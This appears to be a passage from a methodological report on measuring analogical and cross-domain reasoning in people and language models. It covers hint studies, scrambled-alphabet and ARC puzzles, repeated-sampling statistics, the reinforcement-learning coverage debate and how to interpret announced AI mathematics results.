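In 2002, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed a taxonomy that replaces the single distinction between near and far transfer. They compare the setting where something was learned with the setting where it is used, on six dimensions: field of knowledge, physical place, time elapsed, purpose, social setting and mode (such as writing or speech). They also ask what the person has learned, how it should change performance and how much must be remembered without help. Carrying out a given method is easier than also having to recall it and recognise that it applies.

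The fortress story and the radiation problem come from distant fields, but people read both on paper in the same session. The light bulb problem was closer in subject to the textbook lesson, but people met it days later and outside the classroom. People solved the light bulb problem without a hint much more often, which suggests that distance in subject was the greater obstacle, although the two studies differed in other ways too. This report defines cross-domain reasoning by field of knowledge alone, so an agent could show it even with no gap in time or setting.

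Working scientists seem to draw most of their analogies from their own field. In the 1990s, Kevin Dunbar observed several leading molecular biology laboratories and recorded their meetings. The scientists used analogies often, but nearly all compared one biological system with another, frequently in the same or a related organism. When an experiment failed, for example, they compared it with a similar experiment that had worked. The few distant analogies mostly served to explain an idea to someone else. Dunbar could have missed distant analogies that scientists thought of alone, outside meetings. Still, his records include analogies that led nowhere, unlike famous examples such as the comparison of the atom to the solar system, which people remember because they succeeded.

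Psychologists disagree about whether laboratory studies underestimate how well people can use analogies. Mark Keane argued that they may, because participants often lack the knowledge needed to recognise a correct analogy. Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar found that people who made up their own analogies for a political argument drew mostly on topics outside politics. But illustrating an existing argument is probably easier than finding an analogy that solves an open problem.

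Laboratory studies can also overestimate spontaneous transfer. A person who reads a story and then gets a puzzle may suspect that the two are related, and Holyoak and Koh note that this could explain much of the success people had without a hint in the early experiments. They cite a 1986 study by Spencer and Weisberg that found no transfer to the radiation problem after a delay or a change of setting.

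Experimenters also can't control which sources people already know. One student in the 1980 study said he had found the converging-rays solution by thinking of an advertisement about mending expensive light bulbs with lasers. He had also read the fortress story, so Gick and Holyoak could not tell which had given him the idea.

### Using hints to locate the failure

The gap between success with and without a hint shows how often people failed to find a source they could have used. Let b be the success rate without the source, u the rate with the source but no hint, and h the total rate after a hint. If the hint makes everyone consider the source, then roughly (u − b)/(h − b) of the people who needed the source and could use it found it unaided.

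Holyoak and Koh's second experiment illustrates this calculation. Students read one of four stories about mending a light bulb with converging beams, then tried the radiation problem. The beams were either lasers or ultrasound, which was only a surface difference. Several beams were needed either because one strong beam would break the glass, a constraint like the one in the radiation problem, or because no single machine was strong enough, which was a structural difference. The last column uses 10% for b, the rate among students in the first experiment who had not studied the radiation problem.

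| Source story | Before a hint (u) | Total after a hint (h) | Found the source unaided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% | 91% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% | 39% |
| Laser, weak machines | 33% | 60% | 46% |
| Ultrasound, weak machines | 13% | 47% | 8% |

The figures are rough because there were only about 15 students per story. Changing the beam made the source harder to find but had little effect on whether people could use it after a hint. Changing the reason for the beams affected both. Without the hinted condition, the second and third stories would have looked about equally poor (38% and 33%), even though people could use one much more readily than the other.

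Researchers can use more detailed hints to separate the later stages. Novick and Holyoak taught 75 students a method for solving a problem about garden plants, then gave them one about a marching band. The band has between 45 and 200 members, with one person left over in rows of 12, 8 or 3 and nobody left over in rows of 5. The garden method is to find the smallest number divisible by 12, 8 and 3, which is 24, and add 1 to each of its multiples until the result is divisible by 5 and within the band's size range. This gives 25, 49, 73, 97, 121 and 145, and the answer is 145 because 25 is too small. A student who uses multiples of 12 instead gets the same answer after checking twelve numbers.

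| Hint with the band problem | Used the garden method successfully |
| --- | --- |
| None | 19% |
| Use the garden problem | 35% |
| The same, plus which things correspond | 37% |
| The same, plus which numbers correspond | 50% |

Half of the students who knew exactly which numbers matched still could not fully apply the garden method to the band problem, although most of them partly succeeded. Forgetting was probably not the main reason, because in a pilot study nine of eleven students who never managed the transfer could recall the garden method. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) write that people who recall the right example typically map its solution well. That fits the radiation problem, where the main obstacle was finding the source, but in the band problem students also had trouble adapting the method.

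About 60% of students answered correctly, and this share did not differ reliably between the four groups, because students could also solve the problem by checking more numbers. Novick and Holyoak therefore scored the method rather than the answer. They cite a stronger example from *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics* (Bassok and Holyoak, 1989). In that study, 72% of students who had learned certain algebra formulas used them on physics problems with the same structure. None of the students without that training did so, yet the two groups were about equally accurate.

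Students who solved the band problem by transferring the garden method later described the general procedure better than those who solved it another way, who did no better than those who failed. On a harder problem of the same type, 77% of the students with good descriptions transferred the method at least partly, compared with 20% of those with poor ones. These are correlations, but they suggest a follow-up test for an agent. After it solves one problem, a tester could ask it for the general method and give it a harder problem that needs that method.

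An evaluator can run the same comparisons on a language model, but the hint has to be more specific, naming a field, a theorem or a worked example. People who had memorised three stories could try each in turn, but telling a model that something in its training data will help gives it almost no useful information.

A small gap between success rates with and without a hint also does not show how the solver found the source. Without a hint, a model that tried fifty remembered methods until one worked could do as well as a model that went straight to the right one.

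## Tests of analogical transfer in language models

A long dispute about whether language models can reason by analogy began with letter puzzles. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles like this to 57 students and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle, and Webb and his colleagues concluded that its ability to reason by analogy had emerged without direct training.

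### Scrambled alphabets

GPT-3's training data contained the ordinary alphabet many times, so the model might have continued familiar sequences without working out a rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues described a general way to check for this by changing an assumption behind a familiar task, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 5 + 5 is 11. Performance should stay about the same if the model has a general method and drop if it relies on habits suited to the usual version. GPT-4 and the other models they tested did worse on the altered tasks, though usually still better than chance.

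Damian Hodel and Jevin West applied the idea to letter puzzles in *Response* (2023) by scrambling the alphabet. One item with their alphabet runs as follows:

- The alphabet starts with x y l k w b f z t n, followed by j r q a h v g m u o and then by p d i c s e.
- q a h v changes to q a h m.
- What does k w b f change to?

In this alphabet, m comes two places after v, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the one two places after it. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is k w b t.

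In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) altered the alphabet used in analogy puzzles by scrambling between two and twenty letters or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% correct across the ordinary and altered alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with each alphabet, but the models' scores fell sharply when the alphabet changed.

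Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models were bad at counting, not at analogy. To find the letter two places after f in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to count along a list. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used code to look up each letter's position and did about as well as people. The paper's error counts imply that it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with one-place steps and 30 of 60 with two-place steps.

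The reply shows that GPT-4 could often infer the rule once it had the positions. But the code also made the puzzle familiar again. In the item above, GPT-4 turned q a h v into 12, 13, 14, 15 and q a h m into 12, 13, 14, 17, then inferred the rule from the numbers. Translating a strange problem into a familiar one is a useful part of reasoning across fields, but it differs from working in the strange alphabet directly.

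Counting is also a poor explanation for another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used three-by-three grids of digits with one blank to fill in, normally in the bottom right corner. When they moved the blank to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. When asked where the blank was, GPT-4 answered correctly in all nine trials. It had apparently learned to complete such patterns mainly when the blank came last.

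Accepting only one answer can make solvers look worse than they are. Suppose x k l y w changes to x y l k w in the scrambled alphabet above, and the solver must change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into that alphabet's order, which gives j r q a h. Swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, but gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 errors with code, 23 followed a valid alternative rule.

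Some 2026 models solve nearly all of these puzzles. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 puzzles each from Webb and colleagues' set. The GPT-4 figures in the table come from the earlier study.

| Model | One-place steps | Two-place steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with code (2024) | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99% | 97% |
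| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

People had averaged 51.5% on the puzzles with two-place steps. So the claim that language models cannot do these puzzles no longer holds, at least for the best models.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suspects that reasoning models mostly do "approximate retrieval", stitching together patterns from their training data. GPT-5.4's score seems hard to explain that way, but this alphabet has been public since 2023, so the newer models may have trained on it. Webb and colleagues had checked GPT-4 for this problem. GPT-4 did about as well with a second alphabet, and an older version whose training data ended before Hodel and West's puzzles appeared did about as well without code. Long and colleagues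 used only one alphabet. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters, so it would be easy to use a new alphabet for every puzzle.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct answer can also come from the wrong rule. In François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

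Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested models on 480 simple puzzles from ConceptARC, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside". They asked the models to draw the solution grid and state the rule for each puzzle, then judged whether the stated rule was the intended one. OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. The models received the grids as numbers representing colours, while people saw pictures.

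| Solver | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
| --- | --- |
| o3 | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 19% |
| People | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often and return the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fitted every example and happened to give the right answer, but it would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

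The team could not classify about 19% of people's rules for correct grids. Even if all of those had been shortcuts, people's share of shortcuts would only have reached about 26%, roughly level with o3's. The stated rules seem to be reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, since the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the team examined. A model could still have produced the grid in some other way and then written a rule to describe it.

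Grid scores can also understate a model's ability, because a model may find the right rule but make mistakes in applying it. This often happened with o3 when it saw the puzzles as pictures. It drew 29% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. An evaluator should also test a model on each puzzle more than once, because when the team ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, only a little over half of the eligible cases got the same rule classification every time.

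To check whether models had learned habits tied to the number codes, Beger and colleagues changed only the digits in the puzzles, replacing 0 to 9 with symbols such as ! and &. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. This is an easy and effective test for contamination because it keeps the idea in each puzzle the same. Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar notation rather than training on ARC puzzles. Testing models on a few invented puzzles in both notations would help separate the two.

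In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate new puzzles and used it to make 1,600, each with ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. An evaluator who used one grid per puzzle could easily mistake a partial rule for the full one. But a model that fails one grid in ten may still know the rule. If it applied the rule correctly 95% of the time, it would solve all ten grids in only about 60% of puzzles.

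The eight pretrained reasoning models in this study averaged 54% on the old public puzzles and 31% on the new ones. The gap could come from contamination, or the new puzzles could be harder. For instance, the new counting puzzles show the count as stripes drawn over the original grid, which may be harder to read than the separate bars in most of the old ones.

### Sampling programs for each puzzle

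ARC puzzles suit guided search because candidate solutions can be checked against the example grids. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs per puzzle, and Jeremy Berman evolved programs with a genetic algorithm. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and an annual competition, lists both results in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*.

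| System | Test | Score | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt, June 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 43.0% | $40,000 in total |
| Berman, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.6% | $2,900 in total |
| Best competition entry, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| Frieder's entry, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 87.2% | Four graphics processors for 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $26,000 in total |

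Choosing among 4,000 independent programs supplies at most about 12 bits of information, so even Greenblatt's model had to narrow down much of the range of possible programs itself. Checking programs against the examples can also let through wrong ones like Claude's rule about the rarest colours. If one wrong program in a thousand happens to reproduce all the examples, about four wrong programs out of 4,000 will pass.

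The 2025 figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which also reports that at least two people without special training solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winning score was 91.25% and four teams had passed 85%. These scores close most of the gap between people and AI systems that once made ARC-AGI-2 look like a test only people could pass.

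*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that had to run without internet access. Several agents separately wrote and tested programs, and another step inspected and revised their answers. This is still guided search, but an agent that studies a failed program before writing the next one can learn much more from each failure than a system that samples programs blindly. To judge how much of the score came from search, an evaluator would need to know how many programs each agent discarded.

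Guessing is less efficient in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with no instructions, in which the agent has to act to find out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes one agent, Retrodict, that keeps a record of every frame and may not act on a proposed rule until the rule accounts for everything that has already happened. This requirement replaces some trials with inference, though the agent may still go through many rules before it finds one that fits the record.

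Scores on these games depend heavily on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, the same model scored 99.9% with a scaffold that also preserved its earlier reasoning. Much of the model's apparent difficulty in working out new rules probably came from forgetting rules it had already worked out.

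One game shows how misleading the lower scores could be. A reader of Understanding AI's article on the unit distance problem remarked that GPT-5.5 could resolve a major conjecture but couldn't solve an easy puzzle game labelled cd82. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) used the same game as an example. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the game's first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories.

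### Three distances from the training problems

ARC scores do not show how far a solution lies from what a model has practised. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the mathematics benchmark OMEGA to control that distance. Programs generate matching training and test problems, and the test problems depart from the training problems in one of three ways:

- Exploratory problems need a known method on a harder case, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice on eight-sided ones.
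- Compositional problems need two methods together that the model has practised only separately.
- Transformational problems look familiar but need a new approach, because the practised method becomes too slow or stops working.

After further training on the practice problems, models from the Qwen family improved clearly on exploratory problems, a little on compositional ones and hardly at all on transformational ones. A model that had learned only to repeat a method would show this pattern. The experiment used mid-2025 models, so its results are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do now.

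Generated problems prevent a model from memorising particular answers, but its earlier training may have included the "new" approach. This makes successes on OMEGA harder to interpret than failures. A transformational problem also does not have to involve another field, so success would not by itself show cross-domain reasoning, even if the approach was absent from training.

### A hint ladder for an agent

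To test whether an agent can reason across fields on a research problem, an evaluator can give it a series of hints, each revealing more of the solution. Gowers proposed similar sequences of hints for human experts, but here the evaluator gives them in a fixed order as part of an experiment. The unit distance problem is a convenient example.

| What the agent receives | What a jump in success would suggest |
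| --- | --- |
| The problem alone | This is the baseline |
| The problem and encouragement not to give up | It had been stopping too early |
| "Look for a counterexample" | It had been working in the wrong direction |
| "Use algebraic number theory" | It could use the field but had not thought of it |
| The key lemma, that suitable infinite towers of number fields exist | It knew the field but had not found the fact it needed |

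If the agent fails even with the lemma, its main difficulty is adapting the lemma to points in a plane or finishing the proof.

The ladder of hints should include encouragement, because any extra text may change how long a model works. Scientific American attributed the cycle double cover proof partly to prompting the model not to give up. A second useful control is a hint that names the wrong field. If "use topology" helps as much as "use algebraic number theory", the agent probably benefited from moving away from its usual approach rather than from the content of the hint.

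The evaluator should test each hint in new runs with the same budget, because an agent that has already failed may keep returning to its old attempt. There should also be enough runs to measure low success rates. Suppose an agent succeeds in none of 40 runs without a hint, 2 of 40 with "look for a counterexample", 10 of 40 with the field named and 30 of 40 with the lemma. Naming the field raised success from 5% to 25%, or about 2.3 bits, and giving the lemma raised it to 75%, or about 1.6 more. The value of the counterexample hint is unknown, because an agent with a 5% chance of success without any hint would still fail all 40 runs about 13% of the time. The evaluator should therefore do most of the runs without a hint, where successes are rarest.

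The evaluator should also count the approaches the agent tried after each hint, because an agent given the hint "algebraic number theory" might go straight to towers of fields or might try everything it knows about the subject.

There is one informal result of this kind for the unit distance problem. According to Understanding AI, the report that GPT-5.5 could disprove the conjecture after a small hint came from Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, who tested the model soon after OpenAI's announcement. The article does not give the hint's wording, the number of attempts or the success rate without the hint.

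How much a hint gives away depends heavily on its wording. "Look for a counterexample" would leave GPT-5.5 to connect the problem to number theory on its own, while mentioning number fields of growing degree would give away most of the idea. Gowers argued that even the first hint can provide more than one bit of information. Understanding AI notes that in 2023 Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had proved that Erdős's conjecture holds for almost every other way of measuring distance in the plane. An expert who knew this had good reason to expect it to hold for ordinary distance too.

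Ma's result is good evidence that a public model could carry out the proof once someone had suggested the right approach, and weak evidence about whether the model would have found that approach on its own. GPT-5.5 was probably trained before the proof existed, but if it could search the web during the test, it could have looked the proof up.

This ladder of hints is no longer a valid test for models trained after May 2026, because they may have seen the published proof. A model that has memorised the proof will succeed without any hint. A model that has only partly memorised it is harder to detect, because the hint "algebraic number theory" may lead it to recall the proof rather than draw on the field. The evaluator would see performance jump at that hint and wrongly conclude that the model had made the connection itself. One check is to change the problem so that the lemma no longer helps,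 and see whether the model still produces the old proof.

### Reusing the idea on a fresh problem

An evaluator can also test whether an agent can reuse its idea on a new problem. A language model does not normally remember a run after it ends, so the evaluator can control exactly what carries over:

1. After the agent solves the first problem, have it write a short note explaining the idea.
2. Mix the note with fifty notes about unrelated problems. Give them all to a new copy of the agent with the fresh problem, without saying that any of them will help.
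3. Give another copy the same notes and tell it which one to use.
4. Give a third copy only the unrelated notes.

Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time without the useful note, 40% when the note is hidden among the others, and 70% when the agent knows which note to use. The note then adds 60 percentage points when the agent knows which one to use, and 30 when it has to find it. This is the calculation from the light bulb experiments, applied to notes instead of memories. The evaluator should again count the approaches tried, because an agent could find the right note by working through all fifty-one.

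The notes should contain the idea but not the finished construction, which should be useless as a starting point for the new problem. Otherwise guided search alone could explain a success. Frieder's agent for ARC-AGI-3 already keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. An evaluator could give the agent only the rules in a new game that shares one of them, then repeat the test with only the scripts. If the agent needs far fewer actions with the rules but only slightly fewer with the scripts, it is probably reusing the idea.

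Contamination is easier to notice here than on the hint ladder. If the model already knows how to solve the fresh problem, the copy given only unrelated notes will also do well, and the useful note will seem to add little. But the evaluator then learns nothing about transfer and needs another problem. Published extensions of a famous proof are a poor source of fresh problems, since later models will have trained on them. A specialist would have to write new ones and keep them offline until the test.

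## Success rates over many attempts and many problems

To use hint ladders and hidden notes, an evaluator must be able to run the agent under controlled conditions. More often, the only public evidence is a count of successes. Repeated attempts at one problem show how much the agent depends on selecting from many attempts. A single pass over many problems shows how often it succeeds on problems of that kind, if someone also reports the failures.

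### Repeated attempts and power laws

Brown, Juravsky, Ehrlich and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed that language models could solve many more problems when given repeated attempts. They used SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 issues from real software projects, and counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed the tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system limited to one attempt per issue solved 43% at the time.

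When Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in a mathematics set, they found the right answer at least once for over 95% of the problems. Majority voting and scoring models stopped getting better at selecting the right answer after a few hundred attempts, so the extra attempts were useful only with a reliable checker.

Coverage often followed a smooth power law. This is odd because when every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success, the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law.

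Rylan Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Each problem follows the exponential curve, but the problems in a list have very different values of p, and a few extremely hard ones slow the average down. The table shows two invented lists, and a model solves half the problems on each at the first attempt.

| Attempts per problem | Still unsolved if every problem has a 50% chance | Still unsolved if chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% |
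| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | Practically none | 1% |
| 999 | Practically none | 0.1% |

If the problems' chances of being solved on each attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). More generally, if the density of problems with a small chance p is proportional to p^(b − 1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). When b is 0.3, the list contains many very hard problems, and ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share.

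A smooth curve therefore mainly reflects which problems are on the list. It would look the same whether the model guessed or reasoned its way through the easy ones. An evaluator who wants to know how much selection contributed to a particular result needs the success count for that problem, not the average curve. Schaeffer and colleagues found that per-problem counts also predict the power law better, and let them forecast its exponent with at most a hundredth of the computing.

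### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Developers turn a base model, which has mainly learned to predict text, into a reasoning model partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeeded. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model new reasoning or only helps it produce, in fewer attempts, solutions it could already reach by repeated sampling.

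*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after reinforcement learning. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with more attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

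To see how two such curves can cross, suppose the base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, while the trained model has a 60% chance on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30.

| Attempts per problem | Solved by the base model | Solved by the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 42 |
| 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 24 | 71 | 70 |
| 100 | 99 | 70 |

On the 70 problems, training supplied about 3.6 bits that previously had to come from selection. On the other 30, it removed a small but useful chance of success. So a crossing shows that training made the model worse at something, but doesn't rule out that it also added reasoning. A model that succeeds in two attempts instead of twenty has moved towards directed reasoning, even if the base model could have found all its solutions by chance. Some of the gain may also come from search that now happens inside a longer reasoning trace.

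When k is large, a model can also succeed by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base models' solutions to some of the hardest questions. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for most of these questions.

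Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude correct answers reached by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both the right answer and correct reasoning. Another language model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, up to 1,024 attempts.

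Even rare mistakes by the judge matter at large k. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer by luck ten times, and the judge accepts bad reasoning 5% of the time. The problem then has about a 40% chance of counting as solved. This error favours whichever model guesses more, probably the base model, so it's a poor explanation for the trained model's lead. A judge that rejects sound but untidy reasoning would explain that lead better. People could check by grading a random sample of solutions from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

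*ProRL* (Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) answered Yue's team by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer, over 2,000 steps, on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. Coverage at high k still shrank on some mathematics tasks where the starting model was already strong.

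The claim that the starting model "failed however many attempts it had" is based on a finite number of attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. But going from below roughly 1% to near certainty is a large change, a gain of more than six bits, whether or not the starting chance was exactly zero. The starting model had also already learned from the traces of a larger reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't quite show how training changes a raw base model.

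Later experiments suggest that the outcome depends on what the model practises. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model could then combine more than two. The skill also carried over to a different kind of problem, as long as the model already knew the individual steps for that kind. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used synthetic problems to know exactly what each model had seen before. Reinforcement learning raised coverage at 128 attempts only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

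Both sides therefore seem to be right about their own experiments. Training on problems that a model already solves some of the time mostly concentrates its attempts on solutions it could already find, while training on slightly harder combinations can expand the range of problems it can solve. Some of the lost coverage may be due to habit, given the 2026 finding that changing the first word of a trace can change the reasoning that follows. All of these models are small by current standards, and nobody outside the leading companies can run the same comparison on the models that produce new theorems.

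### Ten proofs and an unknown number of failures

For those models, the public mostly sees a list of successes. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of its Astra model. None of the problems had seen progress on its main question for at least ten years. They included bounds on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and the existence of a non-sofic group, one that no finite arrangement can approximate well.

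OpenAI wrote that the total number of tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, his note on the release, took this as the cost of each problem. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, took it as the cost of all ten. OpenAI's wording fits Mowshowitz's reading better, which would make the average about $200 per problem. On either reading, the figure covers only problems that the model solved.

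Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each. Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, repeated a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. Persiflage could not say how well placed the source was, but thought the number was in the expected range.

If the rumour is right and failures cost as much as successes, OpenAI spent about $10,000 or $100,000 for each result, depending on how the rumour is read. Neither sum is large for a problem of this standing. The number of problems OpenAI tried is missing, and it matters more than the price for judging the model. Ten successes in ten tries would mean that the model could solve nearly any problem of this type, while ten in 500 would mean that OpenAI had searched a long list for the problems that suited it.

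An informal replication shows how misleading the selection of problems can be. Within a day of the announcement, Levent Alpöge solved five of the ten problems with Claude Fable 5, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had not included a control group, and Mowshowitz agreed that it should at least have given its older model, Sol, a similar budget.

The complaint is fair, but Fable's five out of ten can't be compared with Astra's ten out of perhaps 500, because Alpöge worked from a list of problems that an AI had just solved. If 500 is the right total, knowing which ten an AI could solve provided up to 5.6 bits of information per problem. OpenAI had to attempt the whole list, and fail on most of it, to learn that. A proper control would run Fable on the full list.

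As far as Alpöge could tell at the time, the two models gave essentially the same argument for only one of the five problems, Ehrhart's volume conjecture. Several different arguments evidently lead to the other results, so a model has to rule out fewer possibilities, by search or by reasoning, to find one that works.

### Teams of agents that change problems

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 came from a much more expensive effort, and the company published unusually detailed totals. According to OpenAI, its agents produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they attempted, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison estimated that all 300 billion would cost $15 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At those rates, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million and the tokens spent on other problems $8.5 million.

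The number of attempts in this run is hard to determine. The agents exchanged millions of messages, and OpenAI periodically used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to others. OpenAI also replaced the model with a better-trained version during the run. The formula for coverage assumes independent attempts, but these agents shared information, so neither 1 nor 10,000 is the right value of k.

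OpenAI also changed which problems it worked on. It started with all the open Millennium Prize problems, a few other important ones and some easier ones. One of the easier questions was whether a fluid without viscosity can break down. Nearly 100 agents settled it in about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the new result to build on. The final effort used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, so it may have taken up to 880,000 agent-hours.

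This is guided search at the level of whole problems, with people reading the results and reallocating the budget. Gowers thought that "look for a counterexample" was a valuable hint for the unit distance problem. The agents here did not need an equivalent hint, because OpenAI used computing power to try both directions, asking some groups to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

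Agents in such a run abandon a problem because another looks better, perhaps long before they would have run out of ideas. A success rate over the Millennium problems that counts abandoned problems as ordinary failures would therefore underestimate what the system could have done on each with the full budget.

### An audit with the failures included

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) gives a fuller account because it covers wrong answers as well as right ones. Google DeepMind ran its AI on 700 Erdős problems. An automatic checker cut the output down to a few hundred candidate solutions, and mathematicians then graded 200 of them.

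| What the mathematicians found | Number of the 200 |
| --- | --- |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct and an answer to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| The same, and apparently new | 5 |

Fifty of the 63 correct proofs answered a question other than the intended one, usually because the wording on the list had a loophole or left out a condition. The experiment's success rate can be reported as 32% (63 of 200), 6.5% (13 of 200) or 0.7% (5 of 700), and each is accurate for some purpose. The last is the relevant rate for judging whether an AI can find something new.

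The automatic checker passed more than two flawed proofs for every correct one, so identifying the correct ones still required human graders. The results are from early 2026, and stronger models have since done much better on similar problems.

### The release of 372 results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published the largest collection so far, 722 papers on 372 open problems. This time it disclosed how many problems the model had attempted, which was about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

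The 372 results give a success rate of 9.3%, but some of them are only partial. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%, and 42% came with a complete Lean certificate.

| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
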